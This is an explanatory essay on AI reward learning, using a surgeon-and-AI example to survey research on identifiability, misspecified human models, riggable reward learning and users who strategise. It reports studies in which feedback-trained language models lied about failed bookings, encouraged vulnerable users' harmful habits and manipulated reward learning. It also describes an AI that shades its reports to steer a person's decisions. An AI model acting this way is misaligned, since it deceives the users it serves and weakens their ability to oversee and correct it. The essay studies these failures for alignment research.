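An error in the AI's model of how she decides is harder to correct. Suppose she again gives reports three quarters of the weight and her prior expectation of 5 the rest, but the AI assumes she gives reports full weight. Her decision for patients at 8 is then 9.25, so the AI takes the difference and settles on b̂ = 1.25. Data from another thousand patients at 8 would only make it more certain of this wrong estimate. On a ward where patients average 2, the same AI would settle on 2.75.

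A mixed ward would expose the mistake, because the difference would shrink as severity rose. An AI that allowed for this could fit her decisions perfectly, as a = 0.75m + 3.25. It still wouldn't know b. The 3.25 fits a surgeon who wants 2 extra points and expected a severity of 5, one who wants 1 and expected 9, and one who wants 3 and expected 1. The AI has to learn her expectation from somewhere else or assume it. (All these figures also assume that its own reports have not changed how she decides.)

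Comparisons have a similar weakness. The 73% implies b = 2 only if the AI is right about how strongly differences in reward affect her choices. If it assumes the effect is twice as strong as it is, it infers b̂ = 1.75 from the same 73%. The AI can avoid this error by offering her plans 1 and 3 points above severity. She picks each half the time, which fits only b = 2, however strongly differences in reward affect her choices.

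### What behaviour cannot reveal

The AI doesn't always have a good question to ask. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This is true because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. This holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do, and watching her in more situations need not help.

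The surgeon's decision of m + 2 may reflect a wish or a mistake, but stranger explanations also fit. She may have no wishes about treatment and add 2 out of habit, or she may even choose the decision she most dislikes every time.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out either of these silly accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program, so a reward and its opposite come out about equally simple. The account in which the surgeon has no wishes and just acts as she does is about as simple as any account can be, because it contains little beyond her behaviour. The sensible account is probably longer because it has to specify each bias and its strength, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving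 it.

An earlier result shows that, whatever an AI does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Inference is still possible. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think an AI system will need some too. Someone has to choose which ones to give it. For instance, the surgeon's hospital might reasonably decide that what she does after studying outcome figures shows her wishes better than what she did before. If she then stops adding the 2 points, the AI treats her earlier additions as a mistake.

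Some differences between rewards don't show up in the user's behaviour, even when she is rational and the AI knows exactly how she decides. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains undetermined about a reward after unlimited data of various kinds. One such ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts it on leaving, adjusted for the discounting of later rewards, so that no plan gains an advantage over another.

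| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of a perfect optimiser who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Every change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Decisions with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between outcomes that keep each action's average the same | Yes |
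| Comparisons of parts of trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping with an equal bonus at every start, and rewards for events that can't be reached | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without noise | At least potential shaping with an equal bonus at every start, the scale of the reward, and rewards for events that can't be reached | Not always |
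| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | Potential shaping with an equal bonus at every start, the scale of the reward, and rewards for events that can't be reached | Yes |

A user who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who never does. How often the surgeon picks a plan shows how strongly she prefers it, whereas perfect choices show only the order of her preferences. The order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who ranks full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above death might value them at 10, 6 and 0 or at 10, 9 and 0. An operation that brings full recovery 80% of the time and death otherwise is worth 8 on average, so she should prefer it to a certain partial recovery if she values partial recovery at 6, but not if she values it at 9.

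As Skalse and colleagues point out, most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless as long as the AI only has to find the best policy in the setting where it learned the reward. Multiplying R_H by 3, for example, leaves the surgeon's favourite decision at s + 2. But the factor matters if the designers keep some weight on the external goal. With half the weight on each reward, an AI that has learned R_H aims 1 point above severity, while one that has learned 3R_H, which fits her best decisions equally well, aims 1.5 points above.

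The learned reward can also be wrong when the surgeon changes hospitals. Suppose operations succeed 80% of the time and her decisions reveal that operating is worth 8 to her on average. That fits a value of 10 for success and 0 for failure, but also 5 for success and 20 for failure. In a hospital where only half of operations succeed, the first pair makes operating worth 5 and the second makes it worth 12.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments work differently, this ambiguity allows the learned reward to assign an action any average value in the second. The result requires rewards to depend on outcomes as well as actions, which seems right for surgery.

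### How much a wrong model costs

The entries in the table assume that the model of how people decide is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one alarming result and one reassuring result about what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

The alarming result covers any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. It is always possible to construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward is learned badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible for the given range of rewards. But the constructed person is very peculiar. In the paper's example, she overweights a narrow band around the one observed action by a factor of a billion, but only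 if her reward parameter is below 0.001.

The reassuring result excludes such people. It requires that the fit between behaviour and reward worsen smoothly and steadily as the reward parameter moves away from its best value, at a rate of at least c. The intuition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding to her. Under this condition, with θ̂ as the learned parameter,

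average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, here the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction of it. The bound is linear in the squared error, so the error itself can shrink as slowly as the square root of D.

The surgeon who gives reports three quarters of the weight satisfies the condition. If her decisions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and all patients are at 8, then c = 1 and D = 0.75²/2. The bound is 0.75², which equals the square of the AI's error of 0.75. If she gave reports 95% of the weight, the error would fall to 0.15, so a slightly wrong model of this surgeon causes only a small error.

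Hong and colleagues also tested the reassuring result that small errors in the AI's model of the user lead to small errors in the learned reward. It held for simulated people who crossed a grid with lava on it while underestimating the 30% chance of going astray or overvaluing nearby rewards. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The AI estimated the pad's position more accurately as its model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot toward one fitted to these recordings.

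In that test, however, the researchers knew which way the model had to improve. They also assume throughout that the true reward is identifiable, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. A better model of the surgeon will usually yield a better estimate of her reward, but her behaviour alone may not show which model is better.

False beliefs are a common reason for models to be wrong. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people, nearly all from one American university. Participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid falling down holes. The researchers told some of them that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants then compared, corrected or interrupted routes. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't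 find out whether their beliefs were true.

Although everyone had the same goal, people who thought the edges were dangerous steered the elf further away from them. The change in perceived danger accounted for a shift of 0.46 standard deviations in feedback (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). This effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't fix the problem. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that perceived danger didn't explain, so some participants may have followed what they took to be a hint.

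Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on this feedback. They base their claim that learned rewards absorb false beliefs on how the methods work. If a method can adjust only the reward, then whatever makes feedback unusual ends up in the reward. An AI could therefore come to count the surgeon's mistaken 2 points as a wish.

Experience might not correct the user's false beliefs either. The researchers note that a cautious user may prevent the action that would prove her wrong. A surgeon who operates on every doubtful patient never finds out how those patients would have done without surgery. The researchers argue that interactive methods, such as the game between human and robot, are exposed to the same error unless the system explicitly considers that the user's beliefs may be false.

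### How accurate personalised reward models are

Current research on personalised reward models mostly concerns chat assistants. In the usual test, the model receives some of a person's past choices between two responses and predicts new ones. Its score is the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the response the person chose, and guessing scores 50%.

An AI often has very little feedback from which to learn a user's reward. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adjust quickly to new people and tests it on two datasets of real users' choices. In PRISM, 1,287 people contributed an average of 6 conversations each. In Reddit TLDR, 40 people each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries, but the experiment uses only 100 or 150 pairs from each person seen in training and 50 from each new person, to imitate the limited feedback a real product would get.

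If the average counts as much as 10 patients, the surgeon's b̂ would be 0.75 after 6 decisions and 1.67 after 50. Comparisons would give a worse estimate, because each one provides less information than a number.

Many methods deal with this scarcity by using data from other people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats each person as a weighted mix of shared reward functions and infers a newcomer's weights from a few examples. This is efficient for people who resemble some mix of the others. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of unlabelled responses and uses the model to predict which ones each user would prefer. It reports the highest average accuracy among eight methods on four benchmarks, for both familiar and new users. But the predictions add no new information about the user, which still has to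 come from her own few choices.

The test users are often artificial as well. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, evaluates its methods on three benchmarks whose designers built the users from quality criteria or combinations of existing reward models. These users don't hold false beliefs about surgery or change their minds over the years, so the benchmarks barely test how well a method handles people who do.

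In *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026), the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, while an oracle used as the upper reference point was nearly perfect. Models that saw no profile of the user also beat chance, so part of any score reflects general good sense rather than knowledge of the user. Newer models may do better, though larger models weren't reliably better on this benchmark.

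A score like this doesn't translate directly into an error in b. Suppose the surgeon always picks the better of two plans, and the midpoints of the pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points above severity. An AI with b̂ = 1.5 then misjudges only the pairs with a midpoint between 1.5 and 2, so it scores 87.5%. Under the same assumptions, a score of 76% would mean an error of nearly a full point. But if no midpoint fell between 1.5 and 2, the AI with b̂ = 1.5 would score 100%. A test of whether an AI has learned one surgeon's wishes therefore needs pairs with midpoints close to the point where she is undecided.

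### Whether there is a true reward to learn

So far we have assumed that the surgeon has a definite b, even if it drifts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that a person always has one reward that an AI should serve. They let the reward depend on the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which can change over time. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

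Suppose the surgeon wants 2 extra points today but, after ten years of practice, will want only 0.5 and regret her earlier operations. If the AI serves her present wish, it reports severity honestly and she treats patients as she now likes. If it serves her later judgement, it compensates again, reporting 1.5 points below severity today so that she treats patients as she will later wish she had. More data about her wouldn't settle whether the AI should serve her present wish or her later judgement.

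Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find problems with all of them. An AI that serves the user's current wishes can gain by changing them. If it serves her initial wishes, it can hold her to an ambition she has outgrown, or help her pursue a life she turns out to hate, like a would-be poet who finds he can't stand writing. The most cautious proposal allows only behaviour that every possible version of her would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, and in some of their examples this leads the AI to do nothing.

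They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without any theory of which self to serve. The surgeon, too, may need only an approximation. If her b varies between 1.8 and 2.2 with her mood, an AI that assumes 2 is never off by more than 0.2, much less than the 1 point by which her own decisions vary from day to day. But tolerating small errors doesn't help if the AI can't tell whether the 2 points are a wish or a mistake, because it must then choose between a b̂ of 2 and a b̂ of 0.

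*Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a blog post about the game between human and robot, objects that the game falsely assumes people know their own values and act on them rationally, or with only a specific kind of noise. A commenter replied that these are minor failings, because nobody can expect an AI to work out what a person wants if she can't do so herself. That reply is fair when a surgeon hasn't decided what she wants, but not when she knows she wants treatment to match severity and is wrong about how her patients fare. In the second case, an AI could learn from the hospital's records what she has got wrong.

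## What the AI learns from a user it has already influenced

When an AI learns from its user's decisions, its own reports may already have shaped them. Suppose the hospital first trains the surgeon's AI on R_G, the reward for matching treatment to severity, and only later lets it adapt to her own reward. By then the AI understates severity by 2 points, and this compensation can hide the preference it is now supposed to learn.

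### An estimate that confirms itself

The adapting AI has two parts. The first estimates what the surgeon wants to add, b̂, and sets the target at s + b̂. The second is a policy that learns by trial and error which report brings her decision to that target. The policy can work well without recording why a report of 6 leads to a decision of 8, so what it learns about her may not improve the estimate.

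Suppose the estimate starts at 0, and the AI updates it by comparing her decisions with severity. For the patient at 8, the AI reports 6 and she decides on 8. The difference, a − s, is 0, so she appears to want nothing extra. Any other starting value would hold up just as well. To reach its target, the AI has to report m = s + b̂ − b, and her decision is then

a = m + b = s + b̂,

which means that a − s = b̂. Her true b has cancelled out, and the AI gets its own estimate back. If it had started at 1, it would have reported 7, she would have decided on 9, and the data would have confirmed the 1.

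More data hardly improves the AI's estimate. If her decisions vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the AI gives its starting value the weight of 10 patients, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.3 in the long run, as often away from the true value of 2 as toward it. Only patients at the bottom of the scale are informative, because the AI can't lower their reports enough. A patient at 0 gets a report of 0 and a decision of 2, which reveals her whole wish. But if one patient in 20 is at 0 and the rest are at 8, the estimate will have reached only about 0.4 after 1,000 patients.

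Asking the surgeon to rate the AI doesn't help either if she rates it straight away. She believes the patient is at 6, wants to treat at 8, and does. This lowers her own reward by 4 points, but she has no way to know it. After an honest report, she would have decided on 10 and been equally content.

A simple repair is to subtract the AI's report from her decision. In the example, a − m = 8 − 6 = 2, which is her true b. This works for any report as long as she gives reports full weight, but the designers must store each report with the decision that followed it.

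The repair is less reliable if she gives reports partial weight. With a weight of w and a prior expectation of μ0,

a − m = b − (1 − w)(m − μ0).

With w = 0.75 and μ0 = 5, she decides on 10 after a report of 9, so the difference between her decision and the report is 1 instead of 2. If the AI adopts that estimate and adjusts its reports for patients at 8, the next two differences are 1.33 and 1.22, and the estimate settles at 1.25. By then the AI is honestly reporting 8. This always happens when the estimate settles, because b̂ = a − m and a = s + b̂ imply m = s. The AI has stopped compensating for her without learning what she wants, and she decides on 9.25 when she would have preferred 10.

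Later outcomes are cleaner evidence. If an examination after the operation shows that the patient was at 8, the surgeon can say what treatment she would have chosen for an 8, and her answer doesn't depend on how much weight she gives to reports. Outcomes can also help distinguish a wish from a mistake. But they arrive late, and nobody finds out how a patient would have done with a different treatment.

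The AI could also send honest reports for a random sample of patients. If she gives reports full weight, the AI can estimate b well from a few dozen of these trial cases. Each one loses an average of 4 points by the hospital's measure and gains 4 by hers. If she gives reports partial weight, the AI still can't use trial cases to separate her wish from her prior expectation.

### Incentives to steer the lesson

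In these calculations the AI misleads itself by accident. An AI that learns a reward while trying to maximise it may also gain by steering what it learns, because some rewards are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A banking career would earn the child 10 points under the banker's reward, and a medical career would earn 1 under the doctor's reward. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the best plan is to ask the mother, which means choosing the goal without learning anything.

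The child would do this even if asking the mother meant losing 1 point, whichever career is right. Asking her would still earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, against 1 for asking the father, even though asking her is the worse choice under either reward taken alone.

Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward that the agent can expect to learn, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change which reward is right. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible world μ such that, after any history h of actions and observations,

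P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. This is ordinary learning from evidence.

If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the learning is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half with either parent. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asked.

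Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The expected reward function is the same either way, since each colour is equally likely. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

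The proposed fix is to define the right reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 points per step. The repaired agent's default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

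| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Score it expected | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a separate coin toss | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
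| The same answer from both, but unknown | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent could predict the answer and avoided asking. Until it asked, it counted half of the banker's reward, which was more than the doctor's full reward.

The surgeon's AI can be in the same position. If it learns from a − s, its reports determine what it learns, so the process is riggable. If theatres are often full and aggressive treatment is harder to arrange, the AI scores better with a low b̂, which low reports will produce. Learning from a − m is uninfluenceable if the surgeon gives reports full weight, because the difference is 2 after every report. If she gives them a weight of 0.75, the process is riggable again, because a report of 5 gives a difference of 2 and a report of 9 gives a difference of 1.

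For this AI, the repaired definition would be the decision she would have made after an honest report. That removes the incentive to steer her, but someone has to estimate that decision, probably best through trial cases. The definition also keeps any fault in how she responds to honest reports, such as the 9.25 from a surgeon who wanted 10. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

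Their conditions also assume that the user's reward is fixed, but an AI may change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first hates being shown conspiracy theories but would come to like them. Showing them earns −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. If the AI maximises the reward Bob has at each moment, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click depends on what the user wants at that moment. If the designers instead have the AI always maximise the reward Bob starts with, it leaves him alone, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his reward, in which case it keeps him one.

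### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chat assistant that learns from its users' ratings combines these problems, because each rating is both evidence of what the user wants and the reward for providing it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such an assistant learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then used the new model in the next round.

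The conversations covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings. In one, users with problems such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapy chatbot and rewarded it for supporting what they were tempted to do. In another, users wondered whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it. In the other two, users asked political questions or wanted to book a trip, a meal or a ticket.

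The booking task is closest to the surgeon's case. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. A user who believes the booking succeeded has no complaint, like the surgeon who decides on 8 after a report of 6.

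Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, but all the users rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, while a minority, whose background notes suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in the minority, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It could do this because it had information about each user, which also allows an AI to compensate for one surgeon and not another. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about them individually.

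None of the remedies worked reliably:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's results on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- Having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task it stopped the lies, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.
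- Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model's scores were the same as before.

Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harm with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But they ran no experiments with real users, and they concede parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as users who have a good experience whenever they choose the harmful option. They cite as partial support a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The 2% result probably matters most, because it requires only a few real users to reward bad behaviour.

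The model raised its ratings without bringing the result closer to any external goal, so this isn't compensation. But it suggests that if an AI's reward were switched from R_G to one learned from ratings, the AI could stop compensating and start seeking approval instead.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains part of the mechanism by proving that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the original model's highly rated answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, and raters give top marks to half of the flattering answers but only a quarter of the others. Flattery then makes up 46% of the top-rated answers, so training toward them makes the model more flattering. The paper proposes the policy that stays closest to the result of ordinary training without being more sycophantic than the original model. In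 the example, this would limit flattery to 30% of answers but wouldn't require removing any that was already there.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve their users' well-being, says evaluators judge answers over too short a period, so validating the user scores well before any harm appears. This supports asking for the surgeon's opinion after the outcome is known, but a delayed rating is harder to attribute to any one answer.

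*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons, although the paper's experiments are preliminary. The AI should change its estimate if the surgeon tells it that a patient is frail, but not if she only repeats that she would like to operate.

### Users who try to teach the system

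The surgeon in these examples never thinks about how the AI learns, but many users of personalised systems do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour.

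Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest got no such information. The player chose all the songs at random, whatever people did, so any difference had to come from what people believed. (This also makes it a good example of data collection free of the feedback loop, like the honest trial cases for the surgeon.)

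Participants who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. Expecting personal recommendations raised the number of songs they rated by 3.6. It also led them to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, as if they were sorting songs for the algorithm more than listening to them.

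Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But that would not easily explain why people told about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often than people told nothing, since the instructions about listening time never mentioned those buttons. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described adapting to algorithms in daily life, though ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided pressing "like" on songs they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't play them too many similar ones.

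The same action can mean opposite things. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that they often skipped or clicked to steer their feeds. Designers usually assume that skips and clicks reveal what people like without their intending it.

Whether a user's adaptation helps the learner depends on what the learner does with the data. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows in a formal model that strategic users can help a platform if its algorithm stays fixed and its interests are close enough to theirs, because their behaviour gives it cues it would otherwise miss. But the data then reflects the algorithm as well as the user, and may mislead the platform when it changes the algorithm. Giving the platform a richer set of user models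 to choose from normally improves its predictions, but in this formal model it can make the platform do worse.

The surgeon can run into both effects. Suppose her AI learns from a − m and again gives the average surgeon the weight of 10 patients, so that 30 natural decisions produce the estimate b̂ = 1.5. If she knows this and adds 2.67 points instead of 2, the estimate is 30 × 2.67/40 = 2, which is what she wants. Now suppose the designers improve the system by dropping the average surgeon from the calculation. The estimate would have risen from 1.5 to the correct 2 if she had decided naturally, but because she exaggerated, it rises from 2 to 2.67 and becomes less accurate.

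If the AI reports honestly while it learns, each exaggerated decision also loses her 0.44 points by her own reward, or about 13 points over 30 patients. If the AI then keeps its estimate, she avoids a loss of 0.25 points on every later patient, so she makes up for those 13 points only after about 53 more patients. Exaggerating may not work at all if the AI learns from a − s, because once the policy has adjusted to her new behaviour, it cancels the exaggeration as completely as it cancelled her original 2 points.

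*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how far ahead a user must look before teaching the platform is worthwhile. In the model, the platform maximises the time people spend on it and knows how each type of user behaves. A user decides whether to engage with an item, but once she starts, impulse determines how long she stays. She gets more value from item B but spends longer on item A, so the platform has a reason to show her A. She can change what it shows her only by refusing A when it appears, which means giving up A's value for now.

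Let r(A) and r(B) be the values of the two items to her. If other users' behaviour makes A the platform's default, and she can't shift it by refusing A only occasionally, she faces a simple choice. She can accept A at every step, or refuse it once and get B from the next step on. If she discounts each later step by a factor γ, refusing is better when γr(B) > r(A). Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed

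r(B)/(r(B) − r(A)).

If B is worth 10 and A is worth 5, she needs a horizon of more than 2 steps. She needs more than 5 steps if A is worth 8, and more than 10 steps if A is worth 9. A user with a shorter horizon accepts A every time, and the platform never learns that she preferred B. Correction is therefore least likely when the platform's choice is only slightly worse than the user's own, even though many small losses can add up.

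A signal that takes a little effort to send makes teaching easier. Suppose the platform adds a button that brings no benefit and takes the user 1 point of effort to press. If A is worth 8 and holds her attention twice as long as B, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can communicate her preference by pressing the button instead of having to refuse A every time. The effort makes the signal credible, since users who are happy with A have no reason to press the button.

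These results are theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them. A surgeon with the same kind of button could tell the AI that she wants more aggressive treatment than it is aiming for, but she would press it only if she knew that something was wrong. If she takes a report of 6 at face value and decides on 8, she doesn't know that anything is wrong, so she wouldn't press it.

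Users who notice an AI's influence may stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who recognised a chatbot's flattery and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. If such users leave while satisfied users stay, the remaining ratings will make the system look better than it is.

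## How much compensation a given error leaves

An imperfect learned reward can leave compensation in proportion to its error, much more than that, or none. Swaminathan and Danks expect reward learning to shrink compensation without ending it, and the AI's estimate b̂ of what the surgeon wants to add will probably differ from the true value of 2. But a wrong estimate changes a report only if another report scores better under that estimate and training finds that other report. We assume throughout that the surgeon takes each report at face value, since she would respond differently if she knew the AI was shading them.

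### Reports on a fine scale

Suppose the AI can report any number, including fractions, and learns from the surgeon's real decisions. It aims at s + b̂ and she adds b, so its best report is m = s + b̂ − b. The shift is therefore

m − s = −e,

where e = b − b̂ is the remaining gap. With b̂ = 1.5, the patient at 8 gets a report of 7.5 and the surgeon decides on 9.5. With b̂ = 2.5, the report is 8.5 and she decides on 10.5. The result doesn't rely on squared penalties, because any learned reward that peaks at s + b̂ leads to the same report.

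Either error lowers the surgeon's own reward by 0.25 points per patient, compared with 4 points before adaptation. By the hospital's measure, an honest report scores −4, the understated one −2.25 and the exaggerated one −6.25. An AI that overestimates her wish therefore does worse than an honest one by both measures. Its exaggeration is still compensation, because it makes up for a surgeon who adds less than the AI's target requires.

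If she gives reports only partial weight, the gap contributes a shift equal to its size divided by that weight. A gap of 0.5 therefore contributes a shift of 0.67 points at a weight of 0.75 and 1 point at a weight of 0.5.

If the AI has learned each surgeon's wish from 25 patients, the shifts in its reports average out to about zero across the hospital. But the reports a typical surgeon gets are still off by 0.2, always in the same direction until the AI updates its estimate.

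Very small shifts may never appear, because trial and error has trouble finding them. Suppose the surgeon's decisions vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the AI compares the average learned reward from honest reports with the average from the best shaded ones. The true difference is e². For it to be twice its standard error, the AI needs about

16(1 + e²)/e⁴

patients for each kind of report. That is 5 patients for a gap of 2 points, 320 for a gap of 0.5 and about 160,000 for a gap of 0.1. No surgeon will ever see that many patients. An AI that instead recorded how much she added to each report could detect a difference of 0.1 after about 400 patients, so the training method matters a great deal here.

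The same noise can also preserve old compensation. An AI that used to subtract 2 points and now has the user's exact reward will quickly learn to subtract much less, but it has almost no evidence to distinguish subtracting 0.1 points from subtracting nothing.

### Whole-number reports

Severity scores are often whole numbers. If the AI's estimates and reports are both whole numbers, a small gap leaves no compensation. With b̂ = 1.6, the AI aims at 9.6 for the patient at 8. A report of 8 leads to a decision of 10 and loses 0.16 points by the learned reward, while a report of 7 leads to 9 and loses 0.36, so the AI reports 8. With b̂ = 1.4, the target is 9.4, the two losses swap, and the AI reports 7. The shift is zero for any gap below 0.5 and jumps to a full point just above it, whereas on a fine scale a gap of 0.6 would produce a shift of only 0.6.

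This threshold disappears if severity varies continuously and the AI merely rounds its reports. An honest report for a patient at 7.7 is 8. With a gap of 0.4, the AI's ideal report is 7.3, which rounds to 7. If severities are spread evenly, 40% of reports are one point lower and the rest are unchanged, so the average shift is again −0.4.

A yes-or-no decision concentrates the compensation further. Suppose the surgeon again decides only whether to operate, and operates after any report of 5 or above. An AI with b̂ = 1.5 estimates that she would prefer a cut-off of 5.5. It therefore gains from shading its reports only when a patient's severity is between 5 and 5.5, and it has to report those patients as below 5. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that is 5% of patients, but each of them misses an operation the surgeon would have wanted.

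The whole-number result is an example of something more general. When an AI has finitely many policies to choose from, the same policy is usually best for a whole region of reward functions. Let d_π(s, m) be how often policy π gives report m to a patient at s, and let R(s, m) be the reward that follows on average. Then π is optimal if, for every alternative policy π′,

Σ (d_π(s, m) − d_π′(s, m)) R(s, m) ≥ 0,

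where the sum runs over all pairs of severity and report. Each of these conditions is linear in R, so together they mark out a cone with flat sides. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour in this way, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a policy is the only optimal one if every action it avoids is strictly worse. In that case, any small enough change to the reward leaves the policy as it was.

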